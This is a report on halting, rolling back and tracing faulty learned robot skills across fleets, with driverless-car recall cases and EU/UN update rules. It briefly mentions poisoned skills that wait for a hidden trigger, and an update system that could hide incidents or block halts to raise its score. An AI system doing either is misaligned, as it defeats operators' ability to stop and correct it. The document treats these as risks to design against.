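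Slow wear is a separate problem because skill-hours on different robots aren't interchangeable. Twenty robots working for 30 days and 200 robots working for three days both produce 6,000 skill-hours, but each robot works 300 hours in the first case and 30 in the second. If a firmer grip wears out the finger pads after 200 hours, the 200-robot trial will end before that happens. Nguyen and colleagues' survey of self-improving humanoids lists worn parts and drifting sensors among the changes that can make a policy worse after deployment.

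Deliberate misbehaviour is even harder to detect, because an attacker can make a poisoned skill wait for a trigger that never appears in the trial. The upper bound from a clean trial doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that later work will resemble the trial.

The operator can test the dangerous conditions on purpose, for example by putting the glossy label under a bright lamp and running 300 grasps. If none fails, the failure rate in that situation is probably below 1%. Since the situation arises only once per 50,000 skill-hours, it should cause less than one incident per 5 million skill-hours. An ordinary trial would need 15 million hours without an incident to show the same. The method works only for conditions that somebody has thought of and reproduced accurately, so it is unlikely to catch an attacker's secret trigger.

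Simulation can cover far more combinations of labels, lighting and bottle shapes than tests on real robots, and it can also help train detectors. Rajaprakash and colleagues found that a detector trained in simulation, with thresholds set on a real robot, outperformed one trained only on real attempts. But a simulator that only approximates contact can't show whether a particular glass bottle will crack.

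Near misses provide evidence sooner because they are more common. If there are 100 dangerous squeezes for every crushed bottle, the faulty version 14 produces a dangerous squeeze every 20 skill-hours and version 13 produces one every 200. Twenty robots running version 14 would have a 95% chance of producing at least one within three working hours, and the tenfold difference between versions would be clear in a few days. This assumes that the ratio of dangerous squeezes to crushed bottles is the same for both versions. If version 14 squeezes gently almost every time but occasionally closes with full force, it could produce fewer near misses than version 13 and still crush more bottles.

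## Stopping a release and removing a faulty skill

Once the evidence against version 14 meets the rule for halting, "stop it" can mean several things. When CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file, for example, that did not fix the computers that had already crashed. A robot operator has four separate actions to consider.

| Action | What it achieves | Who or what should be able to trigger it | What it leaves undone |
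|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the release | No more robots install version 14 | Automatic rules, any signer, any site | Robots that have it keep using it |
| Stop its use | Robots no longer call the skill | Automatic rules for severe events, attendants, site managers, the engineer on duty | Work stops, and the file is still there |
| Restore version 13 | Robots work again | The engineer on duty, after checking that version 13 still fits | Copies, later versions and recordings |
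| Remove what came from it | Other skills lose the fault | The people responsible for releases, after an investigation | Damage already done |

More people should have the authority to stop a release than to remove a skill, because a mistaken stop does little harm and is easy to reverse, while a mistaken removal could throw away months of sound training.

### Who can order a halt

An attendant needs a button to stop one robot without asking permission. A site manager should be able to stop the skill at one site, and the engineer on duty should be able to stop it everywhere. If a robot strikes a person at night, the system has to respond automatically, because there may be nobody watching.

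The system that proposes updates should be able to request a halt, but not to delay, refuse or lift one. It may use the same flawed success detector as the training process and so rate a faulty update as an improvement. If its score depends on completed tasks, any change that makes halts rarer raises the score, including one that hides incidents. If this system also controlled halts, an attacker who took over the training server would control them too. The halt therefore needs its own server and keys, and robots should obey it whatever the update server sends them.

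Someone who stole the halt key could idle the fleet but not install anything. Restarting should require more authorization than stopping, such as two signatures, one from outside the team that built the skill.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, divides this authority within the company. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a Field Safety Committee that ordered an urgent software change outside the normal release schedule, and a Safety Board that decided about a month later to issue a recall.

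People outside the company may have less power to halt operations. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times because its cars kept passing stopped school buses. The district could only ask Waymo to do this. Tanya Topka of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, then wrote to Waymo to find out whether it had stopped or planned to.

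In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. A fleet operator could give its customers similar authority by contract, so that a hospital could stop a skill in its own building without persuading the robot's manufacturer.

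### Robots that miss the order

*Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Bogle and Corpuz, 2026) describes how Agility Robotics manages humanoid robots in warehouses and factories. Its robots run long jobs on unreliable Wi-Fi while a cloud service assigns their work. When the connection drops, the robot and the cloud can end up with different records of what is happening, which they have to reconcile later.

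Bogle and Corpuz therefore require idempotent commands, which have the same effect whether a robot receives them once or several times. "Use version 13" is idempotent, but a robot that received "Go back one version" twice might end up on version 12. They also favour declarative deployment, in which the operator specifies the version each robot should have and software keeps correcting any difference. A robot that reconnects after three days would then correct itself without anybody resending the order.

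They also recommend showing unknown states explicitly. An hour after a halt, the operator's screen might list 9,850 robots that have confirmed stopping, 50 that are still running version 14, and 100 whose state is unknown. Counting the unknown robots as stopped would be dangerous. Site staff may have to find them and switch them off by hand.

Robots also store data while offline, so recordings made with version 14 may arrive days after the halt, when the robots reconnect. These recordings need to go into the quarantined storage with the rest of the trial data.

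### Stop orders and permissions that lapse

A broadcast stop order can arrive within seconds, but it reaches only connected robots. A disconnected robot will eventually stop if its permission lapses unless the operator renews it. Bogle and Corpuz's requirements for devices include short-lived, revocable identities. An expired identity can cut a robot off from fleet services, but a skill already on the robot will keep running unless the robot itself checks for permission.

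Suppose each robot requests a renewal every 15 minutes and each renewal lasts L hours. After the operator stops granting renewals, a robot that has just lost its connection can use the skill for at most L more hours, provided its clock is reliable. If the network fails, robots that are working properly also lose use of the skill, between L − 0.25 and L hours later.

The table uses the faulty version's incident rate and the invented fleet's 10-hour working day. Its last column assumes that 200 fault-free robots lose their connection for four hours during the working day.

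| Permission lasts | Longest use after the last renewal | Most incidents to expect from 100 unreachable robots | Work lost by 200 sound robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 skill-hour | 0.05 | 625 robot-hours |
| 4 hours | 4 skill-hours | 0.2 | 25 robot-hours |
| 24 hours | 10 skill-hours | 0.5 | None |
| 7 days | 70 skill-hours | 3.5 | None |

For this fault, 24 hours looks reasonable. A skill that could break someone's arm might justify one hour despite the lost work.

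Short-lived permissions also mean that a failure of the server that issues them can stop the whole fleet. If the server failed for four hours and permissions lasted one hour, 10,000 robots would lose about 31,000 robot-hours, nearly a third of a day's work. Bogle and Corpuz warn more generally that dependence on the cloud lets a failure affect more of the system.

The operator can reduce this loss by letting robots fall back to version 13 when the permission for version 14 lapses. If version 13's permission lasts a week, the fleet loses only the benefit of the update during a short network failure. This arrangement suits the trial period, when version 13 is still in the second slot and its record is recent.

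A computer at each site could also renew permissions while the internet is down, but the time limits can then add up. If the site computer has authority for 24 hours and issues one-hour permissions, a robot could continue for 25 hours after the site's last contact with the operator. To prevent this, every permission the site computer issues should expire no later than the computer's own authority.

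Operators can use both methods together. The broadcast stops most robots immediately, a refused renewal takes at most 15 minutes to stop connected robots that missed the broadcast, and expiry stops the rest.

### Reaching a safe state

Stopping instantly can be as dangerous as continuing.

| When the halt arrives | Danger of stopping at once | Safer handover |
|---|---|---|
| An arm is holding a heavy box above a table | A gripper that needs power to hold may drop it | Keep the grip, lower the box, then open the fingers |
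| A humanoid is in the middle of a step | It falls, possibly on someone, because it needs its motors to balance | Put both feet down, then crouch or sit |
| A robot is in a doorway | It blocks people who need to get out | Move slowly to the nearest clear space, if the path is free |

The halt should therefore block new uses of version 14 immediately but allow robots perhaps 30 seconds to end a grasp already under way. If all 10,000 robots used the full 30 seconds, they would add about 83 skill-hours and 0.04 expected incidents. The attendant's stop button should bypass this delay, because the attendant may be watching the arm press against someone.

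The simple fallback from the one-robot trial can carry out the handover for a grasping skill. This is harder if the faulty skill keeps a humanoid upright. The robot then needs a separately tested way to sit down, or a frame to catch it.

Moving a robot to a supposedly safe place can cause injury. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the driverless car braked hard, hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over out of traffic, a manoeuvre Cruise had designed to reduce risk after a collision, and dragged the pedestrian forward.

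Waymo's school-bus fault also involved cars moving when they should have stayed still. Some stopped for a bus but then drove on because their software had calculated that the cars were in the way. A robot's rule for choosing a safe state should therefore include a check for people touching it or close to it. If the check is inconclusive, the robot should usually hold still and call for help.

The operator needs separate commands for "stop" and "leave", because a robot sometimes has to move. Under rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, driverless cars must leave an area that officials have closed because of an emergency. A single command that freezes every robot would prevent this.

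### Why version 13 may no longer fit

Rollback restores a robot's old weights but not the conditions they were trained in. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* warns that an old skill's competence depends on the robot's surroundings, which may have changed since the skill was trained. The paper contrasts this with ordinary internet services, where returning to an earlier version restores a state known to work.

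If version 14 has been in use for three months, the robots may have changed too. Some may have a new gripper that version 13 has never been used with, and engineers may have moved a camera or recalibrated an arm. They may also have retrained the placing skill to suit version 14's grip, in which case restoring version 13 alone could make the robots drop bottles.

The operator should therefore record which versions of the skills, controller and calibration worked together, and restore them as a set. The few hundred robots that stayed on version 13 for comparison show how it performs under present conditions, but not how it performs with the new gripper unless some of them have it. Where robots have changed parts, the operator should roll back a few of each kind before the rest.

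A late rollback can also be slow. If version 15 has replaced version 13 in the second slot, each robot has to download the 14 GB of version 13 again. For 200 robots sharing a 1 Gbps connection, that takes more than six hours. Keeping a copy on a computer at the site would avoid most of this delay.

If no old version is suitable, the operator can keep the current one but bar it from working in the conditions that cause the fault. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes such a restriction. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down but did not stop. The same day, before it had a final software fix, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 affected vehicles away from places and times with a raised risk of such flooding. A robot operator could similarly ban version 14 from handling glass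 but let it continue packing cardboard boxes. This only works if engineers know what triggers the fault and the robots can recognise that trigger.

### Tracing copies and descendants

After the rollback, the fault may still exist in other skills. The records in *RoboLineage* form a graph that connects recordings, datasets and policies, and the operator can follow its links forward from version 14:

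1. Block the file's hash on every robot, site computer and skill store. Look for compressed or adapted copies as well, which have different hashes.
2. Find every later version whose training started from version 14's weights.
3. Find the recordings made while version 14 was in control, and the datasets that include them.
4. Find every policy, failure detector and simulator trained on those datasets.
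5. Repeat the search for each item found, until nothing new turns up.

Suppose version 15 started from version 14's weights and version 16 from version 15's, while a separate packing skill was trained on recordings from the trial. All three might be faulty. The operator could find versions 15 and 16 through the parent-version field in the manifests, but would need the data records to find the packing skill.

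A skill descended from version 14 may not have the same fault. The operator can stop its release, test it in the conditions where version 14 failed, and then decide whether to keep it. Quarantining trial data makes the search for descendants much shorter, because fewer skills will have trained on that data.

The search will miss copies that nobody recorded, such as one that another company downloaded and trained further on its own computers. For shared skills, the publisher should announce the blocked hash and describe the fault, so that others can test skills whose origin they can't trace. Investigators should keep one copy of version 14 to study, stored where no robot can install it.

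### Removing a fault from trained weights

Deleting the bad recordings does not change a policy that has already trained on them. In a typical training step,

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηg(wₜ, xₜ),

where wₜ are the weights before the step, xₜ is the recording, g is the gradient, which shows how the error on that recording depends on each weight, and η sets the size of the step. The recording can alter millions of weights slightly. Subtracting the step later doesn't undo it, because training calculated every subsequent step from weights that the recording had already altered.

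Weight averaging across robots has a similar problem. If the server kept robot 1's weights w₁, trained on n₁ examples, it can remove them from an average w based on N examples:

w′ = (Nw − n₁w₁) / (N − n₁).

This is exact for one round. But in the next round, every robot starts from the contaminated average, so robot 1's influence also enters the weights the other robots send back.

The dependable remedy is to retrain from weights saved before the faulty data or parent version had any effect. Suppose version 15 took 10,000 training steps, the bad recordings entered at step 8,000, and the last weights saved before that are from step 7,500. The operator removes the recordings from the dataset and repeats the last 2,500 steps. If the bad recordings were there from the start, or version 15 began from version 14's weights, the operator has to repeat the whole run from an older parent.

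The bad recordings have no influence on the new weights as long as the lineage is complete. The weights still need a full set of tests and a staged release, because the new training run may turn out worse for unrelated reasons.

Approximate removal, which researchers call machine unlearning, changes the existing weights instead. For example, engineers might train version 15 further on gentle grasps of the bottles it crushes, or adjust the weights to make the harmful movement less likely. This can take far fewer steps than retraining and preserves most of what the policy has learned. But the fault may remain in situations nobody tests, or return after more training. The change can also spoil related behaviour, so a policy that learns to squeeze glass less may start dropping heavy boxes.

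If a fault is accidental and engineers can easily reproduce it, approximate removal may be good enough for a small group of robots while clean retraining continues. It is poorly suited to deliberate poisoning, because the attacker's trigger may remain undetected.

A skill written as code is easier to repair because a programmer can delete the faulty lines. The programmer still has to find every program that copied those lines and any policy trained on recordings of robots running the code.

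### Driverless-car recalls

The best public record of companies halting and repairing a robot fleet comes from driverless taxis. In the United States, recalling these cars often means that the company updates their software and files a formal report with NHTSA, but keeps the cars.

| | Cruise, response after a collision | Waymo, school buses | Waymo, freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
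| Vehicles affected | 950 | 3,067 | 3,871 |
| First known event | October 2, 2023 | September 22, 2025 | April 11, 2026 |
| Halt | Driverless fleet on October 26 | None listed in the filing | Freeway limits after April 20 and again on May 19 |
| Fix | On supervised test cars by November 2 | November 5 to 17 | June 16 to 29 |
| Did it work? | No results from driverless service in the filing | Violations continued | Similar events in October and November |

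It isn't clear whether any of these faults was a learned behaviour. Cruise entered "not reported" as the cause, and Waymo left the cause field blank in both filings. Waymo did trace the school-bus fault to a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, which may have been a trained network, but it didn't say whether it was. The cases are therefore better evidence about halts and repairs than about learned skills.

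Cruise took 24 days to halt its driverless cars after one severe injury risk became apparent. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes most of that time to a three-week review of old driving data and simulations. From the review, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur every 10 million to 100 million miles. That estimate was useful for deciding when to resume, but a rule to halt after any severe event would have required stopping the cars before it was ready. Cruise also cited a recent decision by the California DMV among its reasons for the pause. To support the fix, Cruise said that the updated car would have stayed still in the October 2 collision, but this covers only the case that engineers already knew about.

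Waymo's school-bus fault arose when the release of August 20, 2025 changed the software's prediction method, which interacted badly with existing features meant to avoid blocking buses. Those features had caused no such trouble before. The release went to most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo found the first known event about a week later. Engineers identified the cause in October. The cars kept driving while Waymo prepared a fix, tested it and released it in steps.

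The fix did not end the violations. Axios reports that Austin's school district counted five more in November after Waymo had announced software updates. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked on 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times reports in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the known incidents happened after November 2025. This doesn't prove that the rate rose, since the period after the fix was about six times as long as the period before it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

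Waymo halted much faster in the freeway case, the most recent one. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April in which cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational changes in place. On May 18, seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo imposed new restrictions the next day. It began updating the software on June 16 and resumed freeway driving on June 25.

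Waymo cars entered closed lanes again that autumn. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on Waymo's filing, lists eight cases between October 1 and November 6. Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on November 6, but three more cars entered a marked construction zone on November 9. The company added restrictions over the next two days. After California's ban, it stopped freeway driving nationwide.

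Waymo filed a new recall on November 19, covering 4,488 vehicles. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the events behind the recall and was still working on the final fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The repeated failures suggest that an operator should treat the restart after a repair as a new release. The operator could let 20 robots resume first, with new tests of the situation that caused the halt, and keep the rest on restricted work until those 20 have encountered that situation often enough to show whether the repair works.

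## What laws and standards require of robot updates

The main European and international texts on robot and vehicle updates don't require staged release. They require some of the other containment measures, mostly for road vehicles. Vehicle makers follow *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) from UNECE, the United Nations body for shared vehicle rules, and can use the voluntary standard ISO 24089 alongside it. For robots sold in Europe, the central law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds security duties, and the voluntary standard ISO 10218 covers industrial robots.

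| Text | Machines | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Road and farm vehicles that accept software updates | In force since January 22, 2021 |
| ISO 24089 | Road vehicles | Voluntary, published in 2023 |
| Machinery Regulation | Most working robots sold in the EU | Applies from January 20, 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Connected products and separately sold software in the EU | Reporting duties since September 11, 2026, the rest from December 11, 2027 |
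| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their work cells | Voluntary, new edition published in 2025 |

The Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027. The date in the original text was January 14, but the EU corrected it within a week of publication. Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*, an article in a Cypriot newspaper, gives the earlier date, citing the country's labour inspectorate. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists every change up to July 27, 2026, and none of them moves the start date again.

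### Vehicle updates

UN Regulation No. 156 requires a manufacturer to show an approval authority that it has a sound system for managing updates before a vehicle type can be approved. In the EU, this requirement became compulsory for new types of road vehicle in July 2022 and for all new road vehicles in July 2024. The United States has not joined the agreement behind the regulation, so the regulation doesn't cover the American robotaxis whose recalls show how hard software repairs can be.

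For each update, the manufacturer has to do roughly the following:

1. Identify the target vehicles and confirm that the update fits their last known hardware and software.
2. Assess whether the update affects an approved system or safe driving, or adds functions that the vehicle didn't have at approval.
3. Test the software and protect the update against tampering.
4. Tell the user about an over-the-air update, and install it only when the vehicle has enough power and is in a safe condition.
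5. Restore the previous version if installation fails or stops halfway, or put the vehicle into a safe state.
6. Keep records of the versions, the target vehicles and the assessment.

Manufacturers identify the software behind an approved system with a number called an RXSWIN. The regulation requires a new number when a change leads to an extended or new approval. In an example for steering from UL Solutions, a testing company, the number starts with "RX79", after the UN regulation on steering, and continues with the manufacturer's own number for the software version. An inspector can therefore see from the number that the approved software has changed, which ICAN-DEPLOY's identity hash would not show.

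Step 5 covers rollback only when an update fails to install. A robot fleet also needs to roll back updates that install correctly but cause faults later, such as the faulty version 14, which would start crushing bottles days after installation.

ISO 24089 gives more practical detail. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, calls it the closest standard to the regulation. The standard covers an update campaign from choosing the target vehicles to closing the campaign, but it doesn't set the size of a first cohort or the number of incidents that should end a release.

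The UN rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) records a warning that manufacturers may have to change their update systems to meet a new series of amendments. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* lists a further proposal from five European countries in May 2026.

### Robots under the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Directive of 2006 applies until January 20, 2027. It deals with digital components only indirectly, according to van der Zwaan (2026), whose company, Solid Sands, has a commercial interest in software safety. The new regulation covers them explicitly. It excludes road vehicles, military machines, many household appliances, and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories.

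Several of its requirements bear on updates:

- The manufacturer must protect software and data that are critical for safety against accidental or deliberate corruption.
- The robot must be able to show at any time which installed software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of changes to its software.
- A log must keep the versions of safety software uploaded after sale for five years from each upload.
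- Neither the robot nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the robot is learning.
- Nothing may prevent the robot from stopping once it has received a stop command. It must not drop what it is holding, and a lost wireless connection must not create a hazard.

The last item amounts to a duty to design a safe handover for each robot, but it doesn't require a halt order that reaches a whole fleet. The five-year log may also omit version 14, because a grasping skill is not obviously safety software.

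Stricter rules apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". They must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. If software ensures a safety function, the machine must also store data on its safety-related decisions for a year. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A robot that adjusts its own weights while working presumably qualifies, but it is less clear whether a robot does if its weights stay frozen between weekly updates from a central server.

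An outside body must take part in the assessment if a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour ensures a safety function, such as detecting people near a robot arm. The manufacturer can assess most other robots itself, including one whose only learned skill is grasping.

National authorities may request source code or "programming logic" if they need it to check safety. The regulation defines source code as something people can read, which excludes a file of weights. An authority might argue that the weights are programming logic, but it would learn more from the test reports.

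After a sale, a manufacturer that has reason to believe its robots don't conform must immediately correct, withdraw or recall them. If they endanger people, it must also inform the authorities. "Recall" here means getting the robot back, so a software repair that American regulators would call a recall would be a corrective action. The regulation doesn't specify an incident rate at which a manufacturer has "reason to believe", so a manufacturer could use Wald's test or a written list of severe events to decide.

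### Security updates and reporting

The European Union's Machinery Regulation covers attacks only where they affect safety, and one of its explanatory recitals allows for separate cybersecurity laws. The main one for products is the Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to most hardware and software with a data connection, so a skill sold on its own in a marketplace can fall under it too.

From December 11, 2027, the Act requires manufacturers to distribute updates securely, protect programs against unauthorised changes, and repair vulnerabilities without delay. Where technically feasible, they must supply security repairs separately from new functions. Robots could then receive an urgent repair without also receiving a retrained grasp. The Act also favours automatic security updates by default, but its recitals exempt industrial settings where an automatic update could disrupt operations.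 A factory could therefore try a repair on a few robots first, although a long trial would be hard to reconcile with "without delay".

The reporting duties already apply, including to products sold before the Act's main start date. A manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident. These duties would cover an attacker using a stolen signing key to send out hostile skills, but not a training mistake that made robots crush bottles.

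### ISO 10218 and industrial robots

ISO 10218 has two parts, one for companies that make industrial robots and one for integrators, who build the robots into work cells. The 2025 edition states the requirements for safety functions more explicitly, incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share space with people, and adds cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety. The standard does not cover household or medical robots.

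The standard mostly covers safeguards around the task program, such as limits on speed and force, protective stops and safe distances from people. This suits learned skills fairly well, because those limits can stay in place while the weights change. The integrator also has to assess the whole application, including the gripper and the objects it handles. If a new skill had an arm handle kitchen knives instead of cardboard boxes, the integrator would have to review that assessment, even if the arm stayed within its old speed limit. Neither part of the standard specifies how many robots should try a new skill first.

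Using the standard is voluntary. In the EU, it can give a robot a legal presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers, but only once the EU has listed it for that purpose in its Official Journal.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026. It kept the Machinery Regulation's start date but changed how the EU's AI Act applies to machines. Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems no longer apply to machinery directly, and the European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, explains that, in principle, manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

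Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves machinery without equivalent AI-specific duties for two years. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but the article argues that these can't replace legal duties. However, those duties were not due to apply to AI in products until August 2027, and the Omnibus postponed them to August 2028 for other products as well. Machinery therefore loses one year compared with the original timetable, or more if the Commission is late.

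The new requirements will probably not apply to most grasping skills. They cover AI systems that count as high-risk, which for machinery largely means those that already need an outside assessment.

### Containment measures that no text requires

| Measure | Nearest requirement | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | UN Regulation No. 156 requires protected updates and identified target vehicles. The two EU laws require protection against tampering. | Expiry dates, robot limits and rules on passing skills on |
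| Cohorts | None | A first group, a soak period and comparison robots |
| Limits on reach | The Machinery Regulation confines self-evolving machines to their defined task and space. | A maximum number of robots |
| Evidence for a halt | The Machinery Regulation requires action on suspected non-conformity. The Cyber Resilience Act requires reports of security incidents. | An incident threshold chosen before release |
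| Rollback | UN Regulation No. 156 covers failed installations. | Return from a version that installs correctly but works badly |
| Lineage | The Machinery Regulation requires a log of safety software versions. | Quarantined training data and a search for later skills with the same fault |

The laws mostly concern whether one machine is safe and whether its software is genuine. They don't limit how many machines can have the same fault at once.

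### When an update needs a new assessment

Under the Machinery Regulation, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, and whoever makes the change takes on the manufacturer's duties. All four of these conditions must hold:

1. Somebody changes the robot, physically or digitally, after it has gone on the market or into use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
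3. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. The robot then needs either new guards or protective devices that involve altering its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

The faulty version 14 would probably not qualify. Its developer planned the update, and crushed bottles don't require a new guard. The regulation also measures risk by injury and damage to health, so a broken bottle matters only if the glass might cut someone. A tenfold rise in incidents could still show that the robots no longer conform, which would trigger the duty to correct them.

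Suppose instead that a warehouse trains its own robots to swing heavy boxes across an aisle where people walk, and that this is safe only with a new laser scanner wired into the safety controller. All four conditions then hold, so the warehouse has to assess the changed robots and declare that they conform, as if it had built them. Teaching a humanoid to carry tall loads could also meet the conditions if the robot needed wider feet to stay upright.

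The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who take on the manufacturer's duties if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance, even if it needs no new guards. A dealer that retrains a skill before delivering the robot should therefore be more careful than a warehouse that does so afterwards.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, a change is substantial if it affects compliance with the Act's security requirements or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. Teaching a packing robot to lift patients would alter its purpose even if the robot needed no new hardware.

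### Approving a range of changes in advance

The second condition, that the manufacturer did not foresee the change, gives manufacturers a reason to describe future updates before the first sale. According to the recitals, the original risk assessment should address software updates foreseen at that time. A manufacturer might state that later versions of the grasping skill may have new weights but will never grip with more than 15 newtons, move faster than 0.5 m/s or reach beyond the packing table. It would also list the tests each version must pass.

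The manufacturer's best argument against outside assessment of every version is speed. If an assessment took six weeks and the developer had a new version every week, six more versions would be waiting by the time the first was approved, and repairs would be delayed too. An assessor could also examine the limits and the testing process more thoroughly once than it could examine 50 versions a year. The Machinery Regulation already lets manufacturers of learned safety systems choose an assessment of their whole quality system instead of a single design.

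Other laws allow for changes planned in advance. Under the AI Act, changes to a learning system are not substantial modifications if the provider specified and documented them at the first assessment. That rule no longer covers machinery, and the Commission does not have to copy it into the Machinery Regulation. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes to a medical device, including one that uses machine learning. The maker describes the changes, their risks and how it will test them, and needs no new approval for a change that follows the plan.

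Nguyen and colleagues express a similar idea mathematically. A robot may adopt an update only if it falls within an admissible region, and their formula penalises changes that come faster than anyone can verify them. But the region depends on the robot's current state, so it can drift with each update. A gate that compares each version only with the previous one has the same problem. Approving updates in advance would need limits tied to the original robot.

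One safety objection to advance approval is that its limits don't cover every hazard. A robot can stay below 15 newtons and 0.5 m/s and still set a glass bottle on the edge of the table, or misjudge which object is a hand. Less measurable limits, such as "handles glass carefully", have to be checked with tests that easily miss rare faults. Manufacturers also have an incentive to describe future changes as broadly as possible, since a broader description means fewer new assessments. The Machinery Regulation doesn't specify how precisely a change must be forecast to count as foreseen.

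Wear on a robot's body can also make an approved limit wrong, even if the software never changes. Nguyen and colleagues found that current safeguards for self-improving humanoids largely do not cover changes to the body.

Advance approval seems reasonable for a grasping skill if a separate controller enforces the limits and no update can alter that controller. It is much harder to justify for a learned system that detects people, because updates would change the protection itself.
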